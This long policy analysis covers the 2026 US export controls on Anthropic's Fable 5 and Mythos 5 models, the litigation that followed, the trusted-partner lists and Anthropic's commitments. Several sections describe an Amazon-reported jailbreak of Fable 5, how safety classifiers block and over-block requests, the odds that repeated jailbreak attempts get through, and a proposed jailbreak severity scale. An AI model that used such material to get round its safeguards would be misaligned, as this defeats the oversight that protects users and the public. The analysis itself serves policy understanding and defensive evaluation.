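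Kessler may well be right that the letters did not require consultation. But the House members had asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology, and permission to skip consultation on a letter does not obviously extend to that process. Nor does it help determine whether using a hosted model is an export. Users receive Claude's answers rather than a copy of Claude, and approval from other departments would not have changed that.

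The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services" under another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over a wide range of foreign transactions. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the act as an even weaker basis for the June 12 order, partly because the act bars controls on "informational materials", and an AI model's answers arguably qualify.

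### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech raised these questions in a lawsuit in federal court in Washington, DC. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion's Canadian software developers could not do their jobs without Anthropic's models, The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In its complaint, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

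Legion alleged that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also planned to seek an injunction while the case went on. It argued, among other things, that Fable 5 is informational material. This argument was probably weaker than the one from the ordinary meaning of "export", because the protection for informational material comes from the emergency powers law, and the two provisions Lutnick is known to have cited belong to export law.

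The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access to its models, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion", but Legion had little left to ask the court for once the order was gone.

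No court has ruled on whether letting a foreign person use a hosted model is an export. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns the company's designation as a supply-chain risk and the related bans on doing business with it, not export controls.

Lutnick also has not conceded that foreign use of the models was never an export. In his June 30 letter, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). At the July hearing, Kessler said developers were now aware that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order. A company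 facing criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue later, as Anthropic did. If BIS then withdraws each order within weeks, it could keep restricting models this way for years before a judge considers whether it has the authority.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the question by changing the statute. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport or transfer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Read literally, this includes a German engineer who uses a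 server in Virginia, whether from Munich or New York.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence against Lutnick's reading, since Congress would have little reason to give BIS a power it already had. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version in December 2025, they acknowledged that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). This is decent evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but it is not conclusive, because "explicitly" leaves room for an implied power and Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. The sponsors were also thinking mainly about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, not about people who use a finished model.

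As of July 30, 2026, the Senate had not voted on its version. Freshfields gave the bill "a meaningful chance" of becoming law, either on its own or as part of the annual defense bill.

The Senate version might not cover hosted models anyway. PRIA's summary of the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*, describes it as covering foreign use of Infrastructure as a Service (rented computing power) to reach technology on the Commerce Control List. IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for its main purpose of controlling rented chips. Anthropic's customers use a finished service rather than raw computing power, and the control list has had no entry for model weights since November. If the Senate version became law unchanged, BIS could stop a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in Virginia, but it would probably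 still have to rely on Lutnick's reading of "export" to stop that company from using Mythos 5.

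## Who counted as a trusted partner

Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", but in the summer of 2026 at least four groups of organizations went by that or a similar name. Anthropic chose the partners in Project Glasswing, and Lutnick approved the organizations in Annex A. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 provides for trusted partners who get powerful models early. On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved trusted partners. News reports often treated these groups as one, and some organizations probably did belong to more than one, but belonging to one group did not entitle an organization to join another.

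| Group | Who chose | Published criteria | Size | Foreign organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Anthropic | An attack on the partner's software could be catastrophic, and the partner meets Anthropic's security requirements | About 200 | Yes, from more than 15 countries |
| Annex A organizations | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | None | More than 100 | None reported |
| Trusted partners under the executive order | The developer and the government together | None, only a general purpose | Unknown | The order does not exclude them |
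| GPT-5.6 preview customers | OpenAI proposed names and the government approved them | None | About 20 at first | No published rule |

David Sacks had used the phrase more loosely still, for the company that reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### How Anthropic chose Glasswing partners

Anthropic chose organizations based on how much damage a hack could cause. In its June 2 announcement, it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the roughly 150 organizations it added that day were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code that many others, including governments, rely on.

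This approach favors organizations whose software is widely used over those that are easiest to attack. A rural hospital with an outdated network may be an easy target, but an attack on it would affect thousands of people rather than a hundred million. The hospital benefits indirectly when the company that makes its patient-records software finds a flaw and releases a fix. This is a sensible way to ration a model among a few hundred organizations, but it only works if the hospital installs the fix.

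This test does not depend on nationality. Anthropic said it intended future expansions, like the June one, to cover organizations in the US and overseas. It said it would prioritize essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

Anthropic expanded the program after several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Officials therefore had a chance to comment, but the announcement does not mention whether they saw or approved the names of the new partners.

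Reuters, in a report carried by Hiru News, puts Glasswing at about 100 well-known tech companies and institutions, while Anthropic's own figures add up to about 200. Anthropic is the better source on its own program, but both numbers could be roughly right. New organizations had to meet the security requirements before they got the model, and some may not have met them by late June.

### The organizations in Annex A

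No copy of Annex A appears to be public, and no organization has been publicly confirmed as a member. Semafor described the list as more than 100 US companies and agencies. Reuters' source added that it included many Fortune 500 companies and that many of the approved companies belonged to Glasswing.

Some of Glasswing's 12 launch partners, which are all American and well known, may well have been in Annex A, but there is no public evidence that any particular one was. Membership of Glasswing was not enough to be included. On July 1, according to MLex (2026), Anthropic was still arranging access for Glasswing's other partners, American as well as foreign. If some American partners were still waiting then, Lutnick had left them off his list.

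It is less certain that he added organizations from outside the program. Reuters' source said "many" of the approved companies were in Glasswing, which weakly suggests that others were not. The government agencies are the most likely newcomers, since Anthropic's June 2 announcement describes the program's participants as companies, nonprofits, maintainers and researchers.

Anthropic described the approved organizations only broadly. In its statement of June 26, the company called them "a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", and elsewhere it wrote of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Critical infrastructure, as US policy defines it, includes banking, food, healthcare, energy and communications, so the description would fit a large share of the Fortune 500 and thousands of smaller organizations that were not on the list. It does not explain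 why some organizations that fit were approved and others were not.

Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic has explained how they chose the names. Only two weeks passed between Lutnick's letters, which seems too short for his department to have examined more than 100 organizations one by one. A Pentagon agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic itself before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials more likely started from names that Anthropic supplied, removed any that worried them and perhaps added some of their own. This is a guess, but it would explain the overlap with Glasswing.

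Export law allowed the list to include foreign organizations, so leaving them out was a choice. Lutnick exempted exports "to entities identified in Annex A", and the quoted wording does not require those entities to be American. He could have let a British hospital have Mythos 5 by adding its name. Such an exemption is most useful to foreign recipients, because Anthropic needed no license to supply an American company in the United States.

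### Executive Order 14409

The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The signed order allows the government 30 days with a new model, compared with up to 90 in the draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted.

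The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
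2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on falls into this category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

All of this is voluntary for developers. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and the first to see the model.

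The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though summaries often describe them as coming before a public or broader release. The public may therefore have to wait longer. If a developer finished a covered frontier model on September 1 and gave the government the full 30 days, the trusted partners would get it in early October, and everyone else would get it whenever the developer thought it was ready. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, and it does not require a public release.

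The order does not define "trusted partner". It gives only the purpose of early access, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners and notes that the order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined.

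Another part of the order would fit a much broader definition of trusted partner. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help government bodies at every level get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The same help is meant for critical infrastructure operators, and the order's examples include small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. Anthropic's test for Glasswing tends to leave out these kinds of operators. The order does not connect this passage with the selection of trusted partners. If the hospitals and banks counted, the government would need a way to judge thousands of organizations, many with hardly any security staff.

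Lutnick drew up Annex A under export law, on his own signature, and not through this process, though the two use similar terms. The "Covered Models" in his letters are Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whereas a "covered frontier model" under the order is one that has crossed the NSA's threshold, which the agencies had until August 1 to set. The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security lead the work under the order and only have to consult Commerce.

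### The disclaimer about licensing

The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it should be taken to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Lutnick required a license for two such models ten days later.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, a White House official said the order's disclaimer bars any mandatory licensing, so companies need no permission to release their models.

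Both readings go further than the text. The disclaimer stops officials from citing that section of the order as their authority for a license requirement, but it does not remove their powers under other laws. A later section expressly preserves each department's legal authority. Lutnick cited the export-control statute and its regulations, not the order, so his June 12 letter did not violate the order's wording. But the letter made the promise of a voluntary system less believable, because developers deciding whether to take part now know that a letter from Commerce might follow a refusal.

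### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on Saturday, August 1. The following Monday, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it and would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. The White House also did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

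The order classifies the benchmarking process, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but it does not classify the voluntary framework. Even so, the White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by October 13, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*.

The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework defines "trusted partner". Conner lists other things that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies that have seen the document may know the answers.

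Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which gives a hypothetical example of what the lack of public rules permits. The administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Conner offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published document would rule it out.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

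OpenAI's group of partners came about because two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its system for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week to discuss the model, according to Quartz (2026).

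OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would want to approve each customer. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI hoped to add more the following week.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like little more than a notification. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports something in between, in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. The memo, which implies that the government had a veto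 in practice, is probably the best guide to how the process worked, because Altman was explaining to staff why they could not launch as planned.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to comply with a request, not a legally binding order, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. No known rule would have made it illegal for OpenAI to give the model to a 21st company without asking, whereas Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties if it had given Mythos 5 to a foreign company outside Annex A on the same day.

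Anthropic and OpenAI also trusted their partners with different things. Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on the model that organizations in Annex A received, and it did not intend to sell the model to the public in that form. OpenAI kept its safeguards on for the preview and warned customers that these might block or delay some legitimate requests. Its customers were partly testing a product that the public would soon have, and OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of ordinary work.

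In this respect the GPT-5.6 preview was much closer than Annex A to what the executive order describes. OpenAI discussed the model with the government for about a month, then gave it to partners the two sides had agreed on. During the preview, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, less than two weeks after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

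A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for this release. The White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That may be legally correct, but it poorly describes the two weeks in which OpenAI held back a finished product and cleared its customers with the government.

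OpenAI did not name its partners in the announcement or say whether any were foreign. But it complained that the process kept its best tools from "global partners who need them", which suggests that few or no foreign organizations were in the first group.

### Two foreign organizations

The South Korean telecommunications company met Anthropic's test for a trusted partner but not that of officials, who suspected it of ties to China. Anthropic was looking for organizations like national telecommunications networks, because an attack on one could cut off tens of millions of people. Officials were concerned about where the model might go once the company had it.

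A good selection process would consider both a company's importance and its foreign ties. The two are unrelated, so Anthropic could apply its own criterion perfectly and still choose partners who alarmed the government. The evidence against this company is not public, and the reports do not establish that it misused the model or passed it on.

Under the executive order, officials could raise such an objection before a partner gets access, but with Glasswing they seem to have raised it afterwards. It is unclear whether the telecommunications company that Anthropic reportedly cut off at the government's request was the South Korean one. Either way, the government already had considerable influence over Glasswing's membership before it used export law. The question did not arise for Annex A, because Lutnick approved only US institutions.

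ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is a harder case because its claim to be a cyber defender is probably as strong as any foreign body's. It reportedly received an invitation to Glasswing and was then turned down. ENISA is a foreign person under export law, so from June 12 Anthropic needed a license to give it Mythos 5. The June 26 letter did not change this, since the reported list contained no foreign organizations. But neither letter named Mythos Preview, the April model, so neither would have stopped Anthropic from giving ENISA that model.

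ENISA fits the purpose of Anthropic's criterion better than it fits the criterion itself. An attack on ENISA's own software would probably not affect 100 million people. But the agency supports and coordinates the cyber defenses of EU countries, and its value as a partner would come from sharing what it learned with them. That sharing might also make an American official nervous, because the information could reach many people across 27 governments.

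The executive order does not settle ENISA's position. It sets no nationality requirement for trusted partners, but it is mostly about American security, and its examples of who should get help are American. In October, Conner still could not answer whether a developer can share a covered frontier model with a foreign government. Semafor reported in June that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

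### Federal agencies and the ban on Anthropic

The government agencies are the most surprising entries in Annex A, because four months earlier Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

The order came out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs.

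Trump announced the ban in a social media post at 3:47 pm on February 27, before the deadline had passed. By March 3, he and Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. In mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

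Annex A did not lift any of this. The exemption in Lutnick's letter let Anthropic supply a listed agency without an export license. In late June, whether the agency could use an Anthropic product at all still depended on the ban and on Anthropic's lawsuit challenging it.

Defense contractors were probably in a similar position. The names in Annex A are not public, but many Fortune 500 companies sell to the Pentagon, so the list likely included some of them. If so, one cabinet secretary approved them to receive Anthropic's most sensitive model after another had forbidden them to deal with the company.

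The two policies are a little easier to reconcile because they concern different kinds of trust. Lutnick's trusted partners were organizations that could be trusted with the model. Hegseth's complaint was about Anthropic, which the Pentagon said it could not trust "to ensure the integrity of its models." The government could believe both that an agency would handle Mythos 5 responsibly and that Anthropic might tamper with it. But then it would make no sense to put the agency on the list, because the government should not defend its networks with a model that its maker might sabotage.

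The federal court in San Francisco noticed a similar tension in its August 27 ruling. It pointed out that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", which did not fit with a real fear of sabotage. The court granted Anthropic summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial, on most of its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by penalizing it without the required process. It also found that the supply-chain designation broke the statute Hegseth had relied on.

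Although Anthropic won other claims, the court ruled for the government on one constitutional claim and on some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. It also confirmed that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI suppliers. An agency in Annex A could therefore decline Mythos 5 for any ordinary reason, such as cost or a preference for OpenAI.

Other parts of the administration wanted agencies to have models like Mythos 5. The June 2 executive order calls for getting covered frontier models to federal agencies where appropriate. Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither policy names Anthropic, but Mythos 5 was among the best models for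 cyber defense in June.

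## What Anthropic had to do in return

Anthropic made several promises to get its models back, and it also changed Fable 5. Some terms bound the company more firmly than others, depending on their type. A condition is a requirement that ends access if broken. A commitment here means a promise to the government that Lutnick recorded in a letter, while a voluntary pledge is one that Anthropic published itself. A reserved power is an action the government said it might still take.

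| Term | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients must be in Annex A, work for an organization that is, or work for Anthropic | June 26 letter | Condition, until June 30 |
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 26 letter | Commitment |
| Detect and address security risks | June 30 letter | Commitment |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | June 30 letter | Commitment |
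| Report malicious activity | June 30 letter | Commitment |
| Give the government early access, share information, support joint research and work toward a common industry standard | Anthropic's June 30 post | Voluntary pledge |
| Develop a severity scale for jailbreaks and watch for reports of them around the clock | Anthropic's June 30 post | Voluntary pledge |
| Change the list or the scope of the license requirement | June 26 letter | Reserved power |
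| Reimpose a license requirement | June 30 letter | Reserved power |

The only published condition concerned who received Mythos 5, and it had no further effect once Lutnick withdrew the license requirement. If Anthropic broke a promise, no published term would automatically end anyone's access, and Lutnick would have to act first.

### The commitments in the letters

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios noted that he did not elaborate. "Releases" is the most important word, because it could mean anything from telling officials a launch date to waiting for their approval.

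Lutnick was a little more specific in another letter to Tom Brown on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

The promise about future models was probably the most valuable of these to the government, because AI companies replace their models every few months. Four days earlier, the commitment had covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic released the successors to both at the start of September.

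None of the three commitments is precise. For example, a classifier might block a Fable 5 user's every attempt to write ransomware. A company with hundreds of millions of users must see a lot of malicious activity like this, and the published wording does not establish whether Anthropic has to report every failed attempt or only serious cases. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, so Anthropic and Commerce may have settled such questions privately.

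It is also unclear how much the commitments contributed to the decision. Cybersecurity News describes them as the basis for lifting the controls, but in the passage he posted on X, Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Both explanations could be true, since a promise to report malicious activity might reduce the risk of diversion by letting the government know sooner if the wrong people were using a model.

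### The four pledges

On the same day, Anthropic published four pledges of its own:

1. **Early access.** For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it would let the government test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the testers.
2. **Information sharing.** It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials and let them test any new safeguards. It would also show the government its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump's June executive order had set up.
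3. **Joint research.** It would create dedicated teams to work on priorities it shared with the government, and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government tests and research.
4. **A common industry bar.** It would work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The pledges are more specific than the commitments in the letters, but they still leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. They don't specify a deadline for notifying officials or an amount of computing power. Their wording also seems to let Anthropic decide whether a new model advances the frontier enough to qualify for early testing. A model that only matched its predecessor at hacking but cost a tenth as much to run might not qualify, even though it would give many more people the same hacking ability.

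Anthropic acknowledged that the pledges partly reflected nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government. It had already credited the American and British testing centers with materially improving the security of its systems in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The offer of computing power and dedicated teams, however, goes further than letting officials test a finished model.

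Anthropic called these pledges "commitments" in its post, which may matter because Lutnick's June 30 letter reserved his right to reconsider if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". He probably meant the three in the letter. But if Anthropic gave government researchers much less computing power than they expected, Lutnick could argue that it had broken what it had itself called a commitment.

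### The new classifier for Fable 5

Anthropic's most concrete step was to train a new safety classifier. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had got into this margin but not past it, because the jailbreak gave them only routine defensive work that Fable 5 refused out of caution.

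The new classifier targets the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. Even for this technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection also depends on whether the answers that get through really are useless, and on whether Anthropic notices an account that repeats the technique 100 times.

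The new classifier flagged more of ordinary users' harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging, so a programmer fixing a bug might get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The new classifier probably explains the first complaint better than the second, because Anthropic had announced a change only to its cybersecurity safeguards.

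CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A US official gave a less flattering account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove that it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes, but CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic had to make more.

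The two accounts are compatible. CAISI could have thought the safeguards were stronger than any other company's and still wanted Anthropic to close the hole Amazon had found. But Anthropic did not mention in its post that government testers had rejected an earlier fix.

According to the official, the heads of various agencies then gradually approved the changes. Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In practice, therefore, Anthropic had to produce a better classifier before Fable 5 could return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* makes the stronger claim that the new guardrails were part of an agreement with the government. That may be right, but the published passages of the two letters do not mention a classifier or require Anthropic to keep one.

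### Why the classifier does not explain Mythos 5

The new classifier was part of Fable 5. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards and would look for vulnerabilities when asked, so Glasswing partners did not need Amazon's technique.

The order of events also suggests that Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for other reasons. On June 27, the day after he cleared it for the organizations in Annex A, Axios reported that other agencies had approved Fable 5 but the Pentagon and the NSA still had not.

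A better explanation is that the choice of users took the place of the classifier. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards in early July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing, in which experts break into a system with its owner's permission, and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. The classifiers aim to block these too.
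- **Low-risk dual uses** include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging or installing software updates, should go through, apart from false positives.

For the high-risk category, Anthropic wrote that legitimate work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorization. A classifier can rarely determine whether a bank hired the person asking to break into its network. Anthropic therefore planned to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". It already limited Mythos 5 to organizations it had vetted, and Annex A narrowed that group further.

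This explains the June 26 decision but not the one on June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the requirement for Mythos 5 as well and the list lost its legal force. A new classifier on Fable 5 could not have reduced the risk of a partner passing Mythos 5 to someone else. Officials may have relied on Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity, or on its willingness to keep consulting them about which partners to add. They may also have been less worried about Mythos 5 all along, because so few organizations had it.

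### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued in June about how serious one jailbreak was, but they had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic proposed to create a shared measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It outlined the idea on June 30 and then published a fuller draft, which Mitchell (2026) covered on July 3 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

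The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

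The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is level 0, however easy or well known the technique is. Assessors can then raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

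Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

By the same logic, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have been level 0, since weaker models could do the same things without it. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale that supports its own position in the June dispute. That doesn't make the scale wrong, because a measure of danger should account for what attackers can already do. Otherwise, companies would have to treat a trick for finding Log4Shell as an emergency forever.

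The scale gives little weight to some officials' worry about what the next jailbreak might release. The draft partly addresses this by letting assessors raise the level when a jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses to become more serious. But that adjustment is discretionary, and an official alarmed by any hole in Fable 5's safeguards would want more.

The scale does not bind the government. Anthropic said officials had given feedback on it, and it could become one of the "protocols and standards" in Lutnick's letters, but the company presented it as an early draft. For jailbreaks rated most severe on the scale, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic said it would start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

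### How far the terms could be enforced

Under the published terms, breaking a commitment would not in itself be an offense. The penalties Lutnick threatened on June 12 were for transferring the models without a license. Once he had withdrawn the license requirement, he would have to impose a new one before Anthropic could violate it.

He could do this quickly with another is-informed letter. According to Spencer Fane, he reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", without defining either condition. Anthropic could therefore lose its models again even if it kept every promise, because a new jailbreak, a rival's new model or a change of mind at the NSA could each count as changed circumstances.

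The US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back on the night of June 12, after realizing that the letter would force Anthropic to take the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal.

The threat is most believable for serious breaches. If Anthropic reported a hacking attempt two weeks late, few people would expect Lutnick to respond by shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users. He could instead require a license only for Mythos 5, or only for certain countries, and exempt whomever he liked, as he did on June 26. But even a narrow requirement might lead Anthropic to cut off far more users than the requirement covered, as happened in June.

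Officials would also have trouble noticing if Anthropic failed to report an incident, because the government, unlike Anthropic, mostly doesn't see how people use the models. They might learn of the incident from a victim, an intelligence agency or another company, as they learned of the original jailbreak from Amazon. The promise of early access is easier to check, because CAISI would know whether it had received a model before the launch.

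Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to cooperate, whatever the legal position. It was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round and had recently filed to go public, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could disrupt those plans, as could the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models again. Investors would presumably pay less for a company whose best product could suddenly become unavailable. This gave Lutnick more influence over Anthropic than the wording of his letter did, at least until the share sale.

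### Evidence from September

When asked on September 1 whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked." This is good evidence that he was satisfied, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had kept any particular commitment, because he did not list what he had asked for. He also had a reason to be generous, because he was about to present Brown to the G20 ministers as a star guest.

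Anthropic published more detailed evidence the same day in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a technical report on the successors to the June models. The report shows that the company was using its jailbreak scale, and it cites no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of the scale, so this does not rule out a jailbreak at the level below, labeled "high" in the draft.

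The company had also worked on the false positives, as it said in June it would. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, although it still blocked more than Claude Opus 5. The classifiers still caught harmful requests, including every harmful example in one of Anthropic's own tests.

Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Fable 5, lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that its developers write and read. Less than three months earlier, in June, Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get much the same help from Fable 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks customers from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have, and from writing exploits.

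The change shows that the June classifier's restriction on Anthropic's public models was not permanent. Anthropic did not necessarily break a commitment, because no published term required it to keep blocking such requests. Officials may also have agreed to the change or decided that finding flaws in source code mostly helps defenders.

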